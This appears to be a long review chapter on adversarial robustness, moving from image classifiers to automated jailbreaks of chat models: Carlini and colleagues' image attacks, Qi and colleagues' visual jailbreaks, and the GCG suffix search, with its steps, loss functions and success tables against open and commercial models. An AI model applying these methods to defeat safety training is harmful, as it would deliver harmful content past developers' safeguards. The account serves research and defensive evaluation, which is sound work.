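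Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the cause in the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a category. They repeatedly started from random noise and adjusted it until the network gave a category such as "cat" a probability above 90%, then measured the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one category vary in only 10 to 20. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every picture, so a small change is enough to move a picture into it.

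Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where these sets had fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks were far from the figure for real photographs. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not show that shrinking the sets would make a network robust. They describe networks, after a decade of work, as "still nowhere near as robust as human vision". They add that the changes that fool networks at least do not fool people, though Bartoldson and colleagues' raters suggest this is less true of attacks on the best networks.

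### Carlini's warning from nine thousand papers

In July 2024, Nicholas Carlini presented this record as a warning to researchers working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He was speaking at a workshop held around that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (*Vienna Alignment Workshop*, 2024). In his talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he said that when AutoAttack came out in 2020, the best CIFAR-10 scores seemed to be rising in a straight line that would have reached about 90% by 2024. Instead they had plateaued, although the field had by then written more than nine thousand papers on a problem that a five-year-old can solve.

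"Plateau" is a little strong for a rise from 66% to 74%, but it is fair compared with the 90% he had once thought likely. The slowdown alone doesn't show why anyone left the subject.

Carlini also showed that individual papers could still be unreliable. He tested a defence published that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference. Its network classified 92% of unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. When he ran the paper's own attack on a sample of pictures, accuracy rose to 100%, which should not happen when an attack is working. He changed one character in the code so that the attack lowered the loss it was meant to raise, and accuracy fell to 5%.

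Carlini does not name the defence in the talk, but it was probably SABRE, from the same conference, which he had already broken in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024). SABRE's inventors revised it three times in response to his attacks, and each version failed after he changed a single line or added a minus sign. Carlini called his demonstration a single anecdote, so he turned next to the best work in the field, whose results are in the table above.

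He offered one excuse for the slow progress. The field had assumed an attacker who has full access to the model and can change any pixel, and this may have been too hard a problem. He advised the audience to choose problems that did not require solving adversarial examples first.

### Which attacker is this?

Carlini's example in the talk was a photograph of a cat that a classifier labelled "guacamole" after tiny changes, and he added that nobody would do this in practice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues had examined this lack of realism six years earlier in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Many papers on defences cited security as their motive, so Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers must start from a picture they did not choose and alter it undetectably.

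Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attacker needed to make invisible changes and found no compelling example. The usual one was a stop sign altered to confuse a self-driving car, but an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The other attackers they could think of were not limited to invisible changes either. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the video or add a border, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer writes the message from scratch, and a thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its camera.

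They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures makes this attack easier. According to Bunzel's figures, the best standard CIFAR-10 classifier misclassifies one such picture in 200, while the network with the record for robustness misclassifies about one in 16.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with part of this and set out his view in the same paper. For security, he argued, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them and how reliably they can be repeated. A single gradient step finds an error in most undefended networks. He proposed choosing a model according to how often an attacker is likely to be present. Suppose an ordinary network has accuracy a on untouched pictures and none under attack, and a robust one has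 accuracy c on untouched pictures and r under attack. The robust network makes fewer errors overall once the share of attacked pictures exceeds

$$p = \frac{a - c}{(a - c) + r}$$

Compared with RobustBench's ordinary network, which has an accuracy of 94.78%, the network of Mądry and colleagues is worth using if attackers supply more than about 15% of the pictures. For the record network, the threshold is about 1.5%, or 7% when compared with the best ordinary classifier. By this measure, the slow progress produced a considerable improvement, provided that attackers stay within the 8/255 bound.

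Gilmer and colleagues wrote that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant the bound as a toy problem with easy evaluation, and had hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. Rando and colleagues still used the word "toy" in 2025 when they complained of slow progress. On this view, the bound does not need to describe a real attacker, and failure on the toy problem is a bad sign for the harder ones.

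In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found evidence that defenses against one kind of image change did not protect against others. They tested a network by Mądry and colleagues that read handwritten digits and had resisted every attack within its bound. When they changed only the background, leaving the digit and the pixels next to it alone, a person could still read the digit easily, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. In another test, they drew a straight line across the picture at a random position and angle, with no knowledge of the network, and typically needed six tries to cause an error.

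## June 2023: images break chat models where text attacks fail

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real attacker who needed to change a picture invisibly. Chat models had attackers as soon as they were public, because many users wanted answers that the models refused to give. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, published on 26 June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested whether methods from adversarial-image research could produce such answers automatically. The best text attacks available mostly failed, but attacks through images succeeded every time.

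Carlini and colleagues described two realistic attackers: a user who wants forbidden content, and a third party who plants text in data, such as an email, that someone else's assistant will read. Their experiments assumed full access to the model and looked for any input that caused bad output, because they wanted to measure worst-case behaviour rather than closely model either attacker. They chose toxic language as the bad output because a program can check whether a reply contains the offensive phrase the attacker chose. They expected little harm from publishing, since anyone who wanted toxic text from an open model could use a version without safety training.

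### Forcing only the opening of the reply

Ideally, an attacker would search directly for an input that makes the whole reply harmful. Discrete tokens make this difficult, and it also takes too much computation. A model writes one token at a time, so to score a 200-token reply the attacker must run the model 200 times, then carry the gradient back through all 200 runs, and repeat this at every step of the search.

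Carlini and colleagues used a surrogate objective, an easier goal that stands in for the real one. The attacker picks a short harmful opening of j tokens, t₁ to t_j, and looks for an input x that makes the model likely to begin its reply with them. The loss to reduce is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{j} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

where p is the probability the model gives to each token of the opening, given the input and the earlier tokens of the opening. The attacker already knows those earlier tokens, so they can append them to the input and read off all the probabilities from a single run. Machine-learning researchers call this teacher forcing.

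Suppose the opening has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.8. The opening then has a probability of 0.0004, and the loss is 7.8. If the attack raises only the first probability to 0.5, the opening's probability becomes 0.2 and the loss falls to 1.6. In these experiments the model always wrote its most probable next token. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) note in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* that under this setting a target is certain to appear once its probability passes one half.

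The attacker leaves the rest of the reply to the model. Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins with harmful text keeps producing it without further interference. Their evidence was sample conversations, because the success rates only recorded whether the chosen phrase appeared. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) later proposed that this happens because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a newer method that reaches further, suppressing unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens.

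Many later attacks kept the surrogate but forced an agreeable opening, such as "Sure, here's how to", instead of an offensive phrase. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) calls this the affirmation objective. *ECHO* (2026) objects that such attacks measure signs of compliance and ignore whether the full reply is harmful. Carlini and colleagues had found fewer than ten cases of a similar problem, including one in which Vicuna, an open chat model, swore at the user as instructed, then added that it was kidding and was programmed to be polite.

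### Two text attacks on three models

Carlini and colleagues tested two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA, which Jones and colleagues had published that March, changes one token at a time. It uses gradients to estimate how well each token in the vocabulary would work in that position, tests the few most promising ones exactly, and keeps the best. GBDA assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary at each position. Because these probabilities can change smoothly, it can adjust them using gradients. At the end, it picks the most probable token for each position.

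Jones and colleagues had built ARCA to audit models before release, for example by finding harmless-looking prompts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completes with insults about celebrities. Their attacker could control the text immediately before the model's output. In a chat application, a fixed marker separates the user's message from the output, so the attacker's text has to influence the output from further back.

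To reproduce this, Carlini and colleagues took harmless conversations from a public dataset and let each attack insert up to 30 tokens before or after the user's question. Each attack tried to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The researchers attacked GPT-2, Meta's LLaMA, and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that its developers had tuned to avoid toxic output.

| Model | Safety training | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
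|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | No | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | Yes | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

ARCA, the better attack, succeeded on Vicuna in only 6% to 8% of attempts. Safety training may explain part of this, since ARCA's success rate fell from 61% on LLaMA, which had no safety training, to 8% on Vicuna. But when the attack text came before the question, ARCA did worse on LLaMA than on Vicuna, so something other than safety training must have been stopping it there.

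### Testing the attack instead of the model

Carlini's slides gave two possible explanations for the failed text attacks, "The attack is bad" or "The alignment worked". Image researchers had faced the same ambiguity with every defence that seemed to hold, and he and Tramèr had helped design a test for it a year earlier. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed planting adversarial examples in a network and checking whether the attack could find them.

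For each test picture, Zimmermann and colleagues generated random variations, some well inside the perturbation bound and some at its edge. They then replaced the network's last layer with one trained to separate the two groups perfectly, leaving the other layers unchanged. The original picture belongs to the inner group, so every picture in the edge group is an adversarial example. An attack that can't find one is too weak to support any claim of robustness. The attacks in eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed this test. The researchers compared a failure to an error in a proof, since the claim may still be true but the evaluation no longer gives a reason to believe it.

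Carlini and colleagues built a version for text with GPT-2, using brute force to find the solutions.

1. They took a phrase from Wikipedia after which the model nearly always writes the same token. After "Barack", for example, it almost always writes "Obama".
2. They put a great many short token sequences in front of the phrase, sampling a million when there were too many to try them all, and recorded what the model wrote next.
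3. They chose the least likely token that came up. If the text in front is "The first name [", the model will probably write a closing bracket after "Barack".
4. They asked the attack to find a sequence that produces this rare token, knowing that at least one exists.

The phrase comes between the attacker's tokens and the output, so those tokens again have to influence the output from a distance. Carlini and colleagues built eight sets of these puzzles, with 2 to 20 attacker-controlled tokens and a target token with a probability of about one in a million. They also let the attacks use more tokens than the solution required, such as 20, 50 or 100 tokens for a puzzle with a 10-token solution.

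| Tokens the attack may use | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the known solution | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA missed a known solution in almost nine cases out of ten, and in more than two thirds even with ten times the tokens. So when it fails on Vicuna, we can't tell whether no harmful prompt exists or ARCA overlooked one. The 6% to 8% is a minimum for how often Vicuna can be made to misbehave. Reporting it as a measure of Vicuna's safety would repeat the mistake that Carlini had spent years pointing out in image papers.

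The test doesn't show that Vicuna was vulnerable. Brute force took too much compute on larger models, so Carlini and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 and argued that an attack that fails on this easier target is unlikely to do better on an aligned model. The puzzles may also be harder than the real task. ARCA got toxic phrases out of GPT-2 in 67% to 84% of attempts but solved only 11.1% of the puzzles on the same model. The puzzle score is therefore a less reliable measure of how bad ARCA is at finding toxic prompts, but a failed ARCA search still doesn't prove that none exist.

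### Pictures as prompts

In chat models that accept pictures as well as text, a network called an image encoder summarises each picture as lists of numbers. Another component converts these into the kind of embeddings the language model uses for tokens. The embeddings need not correspond to any word, so an attacker who controls the picture is not limited to a discrete set of tokens. Every step from the pixels to the probability of the next token is differentiable, so projected gradient descent works without modification.

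Carlini and colleagues used the same surrogate objective as before. They started from random noise, ran at most 500 steps, and set no effective limit on the perturbation, since a user may upload any picture. They attacked four open models, two of which were versions of MiniGPT-4. GPT-4's image input was not yet public. The table also shows how much the attack had to change the picture, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes.

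| Model | Attack success rate | Average change to the picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
| MiniGPT-4 (instruction tuning) | 100% | 2.51 |
| MiniGPT-4 (human feedback) | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

Carlini and colleagues reported the size of the change to show how easy the attack was. They described LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but by these figures the others needed changes only about three to four and a half times as large.

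When asked for a vile letter to a neighbour, MiniGPT-4 wrote a polite complaint about noise if it was shown an image of visual noise, and a string of obscenities if it was shown an adversarial image. The adversarial image also stopped it from refusing to explain how to get away with murder, but its advice was poor, starting with finding out where the neighbour lived. Carlini and colleagues attributed the poor advice to the model's small size and expected a more capable model to be more dangerous.

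MiniGPT-4's developers had connected an image encoder to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. Vicuna had resisted the text attacks almost completely, so the success of image attacks on MiniGPT-4 showed that Vicuna's training had not removed the harmful behaviour, only made it hard to reach with the text attacks of the time.

### One picture for many requests

Shortly before, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, had attacked similar models with a different aim. Carlini and colleagues forced a chosen phrase each time, while Qi and colleagues wanted a single picture that would make a model obey many harmful requests. They collected 66 derogatory sentences, y₁ to y₆₆, and searched for the picture

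$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{x \in B} \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p(y_i \mid x)$$

where B is the set of allowed pictures. The formula contains no request. The idea came from prompt tuning, a way to adapt a model to a new task by adjusting its input and leaving its weights alone. Qi and colleagues treated the 66 sentences as examples of a "jailbroken mode" and hoped the model would generalise from them.

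They ran 5,000 rounds of projected gradient descent, starting either from a photograph of a panda, with a limit on how much the pixels could change, or from noise, with no limit. They then paired the resulting image with 40 harmful requests, sampled ten replies to each from MiniGPT-4, and judged the replies by hand. The table shows how often the model complied.

| Input | Abuse of a group | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
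|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panda picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Adversarial picture, bound 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial picture, no bound | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial text, 32 tokens | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The 66 sentences were insults against two groups and against humans in general. None covered disinformation or crime, yet MiniGPT-4 also complied with more requests in those two categories. It already complied with about half of them without any attack, however, so the experiment shows weak safeguards becoming weaker. A version of LLaVA built on Meta's more heavily trained LLaMA-2-Chat is a better test. On a standard set of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the attack raised the share of its replies with toxic content from 9.2% to 52.3%.

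Pictures made for one model also had some effect on others. The best picture made for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of LLaVA's outputs that were toxic to 17.9%. However, Qi and colleagues reported only the strongest of several pictures for each pair of models, and later attempts to transfer image jailbreaks often failed. According to *Retention Score* (2024), a 2023 attack by Zhao and colleagues needed no access to the target model's weights because it used CLIP, a public image encoder, as a surrogate.

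Qi and colleagues also tested DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a picture and then cleans it up with an image generator. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 32/255, DiffPure cut the share of MiniGPT-4's responses that were toxic from 59.4% to between 32.7% and 48.8%, depending on the amount of noise. The share was 34.8% with no attack. The researchers warned that an adaptive attack, one designed with the defence in mind, might defeat DiffPure. In 2018, an adaptive attack had defeated PixelDefend, which also redrew pictures with a generative model.

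### The conjecture about text

Qi and colleagues' text attack minimised the same loss as their image attack by changing 32 tokens, the number an image takes up in MiniGPT-4. It used about twelve times as much computation, yet reduced the loss less than an image whose pixels could each change by at most 16/255. The researchers did not conclude that text is inherently safer, because better search methods might narrow the gap.

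Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack "may be able to induce harmful output in an otherwise aligned language model". They gave two reasons: pictures had produced embeddings that made these models misbehave, and existing text attacks missed solutions known to exist. The first reason doesn't fully support the conjecture, because a picture can produce embeddings that no sequence of tokens produces. But people had already written jailbreaks by hand, so harmful prompts existed for at least some chat models. It was still uncertain whether a program could find them reliably.

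Carlini and colleagues wanted stronger attacks so that developers could test defences properly, and they asked that any new text attack at least solve their puzzles before anyone relied on it. The conjecture held up a month later, when Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automated search over text to make Vicuna comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests, as reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

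## July 2023: automated search finds jailbreak suffixes

The text attack that Carlini and colleagues had conjectured in June appeared in a paper by Zou and colleagues dated 28 July 2023. The algorithm, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds twenty tokens to the end of a harmful request and keeps changing them until the model complies, leaving the user's request unchanged.

Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the first version with Zifan Wang of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. They thanked Carlini and Milad Nasr for discussions and comments on drafts. The revised version adds Carlini and Nasr, both then at Google DeepMind, as co-authors.

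Zou and his co-authors describe their search method, GCG, as a simple extension of AutoPrompt, a 2020 algorithm that took its use of gradients from attacks on text classifiers.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

An attacker can only replace a letter or word, not change it slightly. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used the gradient to choose the replacement. They attacked a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four subjects. Such a classifier stores each letter as a "one-hot" vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, where the entry for the letter present is 1 and all the others are 0.

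Replacing letter a with letter b changes a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's entry from 0 to 1. If we pretend that the entries can vary smoothly, the gradient of the loss J gives an estimate of how much the swap would change the loss:

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

If the gradient is 0.2 for the current letter and 1.5 for a candidate, swapping them should raise the loss by about 1.3. One forward and one backward pass through the classifier give these gradients for every character at every position, so the attacker can rank all possible swaps without testing each one. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P made the classifier switch its label for a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. On average the attack changed about 4% of the characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues also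 used the standard defence from image research, training the classifier on attacked stories, which cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%.

Swapping whole words was much harder, because replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the correct answer along with the classifier's. So Ebrahimi and his co-authors allowed swaps only between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and did not replace common function words. Under these rules the attack worked on 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

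Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, avoided the problem by adding a few tokens to the input and leaving the original text unchanged. Image researchers had found that a single pattern of pixel changes can fool a classifier on many pictures, and Wallace and colleagues built on this by looking for a short token sequence that would work on any input. To find one, they averaged the gradient over a batch of examples before ranking the swaps. In one test, the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. A single added word made it answer "contradiction" for 99.43% of the pairs where the second sentence did follow.

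Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2 and found a short, meaningless sequence after which the model wrote racist text, whatever the user typed next. A sequence they found on the 117-million-parameter version also worked on the 345-million-parameter version. They tried projected gradient descent as well, but searching with the estimate from HotFlip was a faster way to find a good sequence.

Wallace then worked on *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which was not about security. The team wanted to find out what a language model had learned from its original training, without training it further, so they searched for prompts that would get the model to do a task by filling in a blank. Their best prompt for judging film reviews put the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. With it, the model RoBERTa judged 91.4% of reviews correctly,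 compared with 85.2% with a human-written prompt.

AutoPrompt uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens for one position. It then runs the model with each shortlisted token and keeps the one that does best. The extra runs are worthwhile because the token with the best estimate may turn out to be useless. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a whole token is a large change.

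### What GCG does in one step

Zou and colleagues still forced only the opening of the reply, but chose an agreeable opening that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". They used the loss from June, the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the whole opening. With image attacks, forcing the first token had often been enough. In text, a suffix could make "Sure" likely by cancelling the request and asking for a joke instead. Repeating the request in the opening rules this out.

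The suffix starts as a row of exclamation marks. One step of the search then goes as follows.

1. Run the model forward and backward to get the gradient of the loss for every token in the vocabulary at each of the 20 suffix positions.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens that should lower the loss most according to the gradient.
3. Draw 512 swaps at random, each time picking a position and then a token from that position's shortlist.
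4. Run the model on each of the 512 altered inputs and compute the actual loss.
5. Make the swap with the lowest loss, and start the next step from the result.

Unlike HotFlip's formula, the second item doesn't subtract the entry for the current token. That entry is the same for every candidate at a given position, so omitting it doesn't change their order. The last item applies even if all 512 swaps raise the loss, because the published algorithm never compares their losses with that of the current suffix.

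The gradient greatly reduces the computation needed. A Llama-type model has about 32,000 tokens, so 20 positions allow about 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 single swaps at every step. The shortlists reduce these to 20 × 256 = 5,120, and the algorithm tests a tenth of those, or 512. Over 500 steps it tests 256,000 candidates, fewer than an exhaustive search would test in its first step. The attacker can change the number tested per step. Zou and colleagues later described the method on the website of their company, Gray Swan, with about 200 candidates per step.

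The program finds a single suffix for many requests by adding up the gradients and losses over all of them. It first caps the length of each gradient so that no single request dominates. It begins with one request and adds another only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. The program can also combine models that share a vocabulary in the same way, because their gradients have matching entries. Zou and colleagues used this method to find suffixes that worked on several versions of Vicuna at once.

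### One position or all twenty

AutoPrompt picks one position before each step and runs all its tests there, while GCG spreads its tests over every position. Zou and his co-authors called the change "seemingly minor" and were surprised by its effect.

A made-up example shows why searching every position could matter. Suppose that at some step only two of the 20 positions offer any swap that lowers the loss, and that one in ten of the shortlisted tokens at those two positions does so. AutoPrompt searches one position more thoroughly, but if it picks that position at random, it makes progress on only one such step in ten. GCG tests about 26 swaps at each position, so about 51 of its tests fall on the two useful ones, and the chance that none of them lowers the loss is less than 1%.

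Zou and colleagues compared the algorithms on Vicuna-7B and on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's chat model, which had more safety training. They wrote a benchmark called AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests, and ran three tests:

- In the first, the attack had to make the model output a particular harmful string word for word. The strings were 16 tokens long on average, and the attacker's tokens were the entire user message.
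- The second used a separate suffix for each harmful request and counted any reasonable attempt to comply, which sometimes took human judgement.
- For the third, they found one suffix using 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones.

The table shows the attack success rates. GBDA is one of the two attacks Carlini and colleagues had tested in June. PEZ, another existing method, adjusts embeddings smoothly and repeatedly replaces them with the nearest real tokens.

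| Method | Exact string, Vicuna | Exact string, Llama-2 | Own suffix, Vicuna | Own suffix, Llama-2 | Shared suffix, Vicuna | Shared suffix, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% | 98% | 84% |

All four methods used 20 tokens and 500 steps. For the exact strings on Llama-2, the accompanying text gives 55% for GCG instead of 57%, which makes no practical difference.

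GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt was largest on the exact strings and on Llama-2. AutoPrompt, the 2020 algorithm, did nearly as well when the goal was only to get Vicuna to comply with a request. The comparison may also have put AutoPrompt at a slight disadvantage. Both algorithms had 512 tests per step and a shortlist of 256 tokens per position, but AutoPrompt worked at only one position per step, so it had at most 256 different swaps to test.

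On Llama-2, a suffix that GCG had fitted to a single request worked 56% of the time, while one shared suffix worked on 84% of requests it had never been fitted to. This is odd, because the shared suffix should have been harder to find. Perhaps a suffix fitted to one request can make the wanted opening likely through some quirk of that request, after which the model refuses anyway, while a suffix that has to work on 25 requests can't rely on such quirks. Each shared-suffix figure also comes from a single suffix, so another run might have given a noticeably different number.

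The July results are far better than those from June, when the stronger text attack made Vicuna produce a chosen phrase of one to three tokens in at most 8% of attempts. But the tests differed. In June the attacker's tokens had to share the message with an unrelated question, and the attacks aimed at offensive phrases, whereas most of the July requests needed only an agreeable opening from the model.

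### Suffixes carried over to commercial chatbots

An attacker needs a model's weights to run GCG, and the companies behind the most popular chatbots kept theirs private. Zou and colleagues therefore found suffixes using open models and pasted them into the commercial ones. They made two suffixes using Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, from different random starts, and a third using those two models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. They tried the suffixes on 388 new requests.

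| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request plus an instruction to begin with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 1.8% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| At least one of these attempts works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 2.1% |

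People usually quote the numbers in the last row, where the attacker gets four tries at each request: the three suffixes separately and all three joined. PaLM-2, a Google model, had even more chances to fail because its replies varied from run to run and the researchers counted a success if any of eight replies complied. That makes up to 32 replies per request. A single suffix succeeded about a third to a half of the time on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, still far more often than the plain request, even though the attacker never had access to these models' weights.

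Joining the suffixes raised the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the longer input and asked what the user meant.

Zou and colleagues give different success rates for the same experiment in different parts of their paper. Their introduction gives rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, their overview of the results gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and their detailed table gives 86.6% and 46.9%. On 388 requests, the overview and the table differ by 5 successes for GPT-3.5 and 26 for GPT-4. The figures for PaLM-2 and Claude 2 agree throughout. The table's figures are the safest to use because the table shows how the researchers obtained them, but whether the attack worked on "over half" of requests to GPT-4 depends on which figure is correct.

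The strongest results also still involved manual work. One of the researchers took the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spent up to 30 seconds rewording each, and got nearly all of them to work. On Claude 2, where the automated attack succeeded on about 8 of 388 requests, the researchers had some success by first playing a short word game with the model.

The transfer surprised the researchers, according to The New York Times' *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* (2023). Somesh Jha, a computer-security professor who also worked at Google, called the paper "a game changer", according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Researchers poke holes in safety controls of ChatGPT and other chatbots*. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which may be why GPT-3.5 was the easiest commercial target.

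Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They released the method in full, arguing that it was simple, that similar methods had already been published, and that handwritten jailbreaks were widely available. They expected the companies to block the particular suffixes in the paper, but they did not know how anyone would fix the underlying weakness.

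### The argument from computer vision

On the project's website, Zou and colleagues noted that researchers had studied similar attacks in computer vision for ten years without solving the problem. They thought it possible that "the very nature of deep learning models makes such threats inevitable". For most of that decade, the failure to solve it had few practical consequences because few systems let the public choose the input directly. They later said the main change chat models brought was that the public could do so.

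According to the paper, developers almost never use the best image defences because they take too much computation, make the model worse at its ordinary task, and usually protect against only a narrow kind of attack. The researchers had themselves worked on two of the three defences they cite at this point, Kolter on one and Wang and Fredrikson on the other. The researchers concluded that the field should look for alternatives to training a capable model first and repairing it afterwards.

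The image precedent alone is weak evidence that chat models will follow the same course, so the three reasons need separate consideration. Adversarial training will probably take more computation for chat models. On images it usually takes about ten gradient steps per picture, whereas a single GCG suffix takes 500 gradient computations and 256,000 further runs of the model. In 2023 it was unknown whether robust chat models would also become less useful, and Zou and colleagues left the question open. Defences for chat models must cover much more than the narrow image defences do, because an attacker can type anything, but researchers don't have to decide whether an altered text still means the same thing.

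Zou and colleagues acknowledged that some of their results were evidence against the pessimistic view. The attack worked less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and hardly ever on Claude 2, although it had worked on 47.9% of requests to the older Claude 1. Companies might have been getting better at safety training. But the researchers argued that the comparison favoured the newer models, since Vicuna was in effect a copy of GPT-3.5. They proposed building similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether attacks on those would transfer better.

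The image literature had already given good reason to be cautious about low success rates for transferred attacks. The network trained by Mądry and colleagues had looked far more robust against attacks made on an ordinary network than against attacks that used its own weights. The 2.1% success rate against Claude 2 with suffixes from other models is therefore compatible with a much higher rate for someone who has Claude 2's weights.

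Claude's chat interface also seemed to run a filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model. Zou and colleagues compared this filter with detectors for altered images, which they said had "universally failed", citing Carlini and Wagner's study. That slightly overstates the study's result, since one of the ten detectors it tested was somewhat resistant to attack.

### Why the attack had not come earlier

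GCG was a small change to an algorithm that had been public for almost three years, so Zou and colleagues asked why nobody had done this before. They suggested that earlier research on text attacks had focused on fooling classifiers, where the difficulty is changing the text without changing its correct label, and fooling one with a string of nonsense shows little. They thought researchers had probably kept this outlook after the problem changed. They added that only recent models were capable enough to make extracting harmful content a worthwhile goal.

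HotFlip fits this account, since the need to preserve meaning left Ebrahimi and colleagues with 41 usable word-level attacks. Wallace and colleagues' work fits it less well. By 2019 they were already adding nonsense tokens that made GPT-2 write offensive text regardless of the user's input, and some of these sequences also worked on a larger model. However, GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse, so the attack had no safeguard to defeat.

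The comparison in the GCG paper suggests that earlier attacks mainly lacked the right goal. When the goal was to find a suffix that made the model begin its reply by agreeing, AutoPrompt got Vicuna to comply with 95 of 100 harmful requests without any improvement to its algorithm. The choice of algorithm also mattered, since GBDA and PEZ nearly always failed with the same goal.

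## Open-weight chat models as test subjects

To develop GCG, researchers needed the weights of a chat model that refuses harmful requests. ChatGPT's weights were private, and GPT-2, which anyone could download, had not been trained to refuse requests. Three releases between February and July 2023 led to chat models that outside researchers could download and jailbreak.

### Three releases in 2023

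Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presents it as a way for researchers without large computing resources to study language models. *LLaMA* reports that the 13-billion-parameter version, which could run on a single graphics processor, beat the ten times larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta meant the model for selected researchers, but it soon leaked online, according to OpenUK's *Meta and Microsoft Unveil the Next Generation of 'Llama'* (2023).

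Vicuna followed on 30 March. Its developers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT, according to The Decoder's *Vicuna*. Training cost around $300, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023). Because ChatGPT's replies include refusals, Vicuna learned to refuse by imitating them, unlike LLaMA. Carlini and colleagues were attacking Vicuna within three months.

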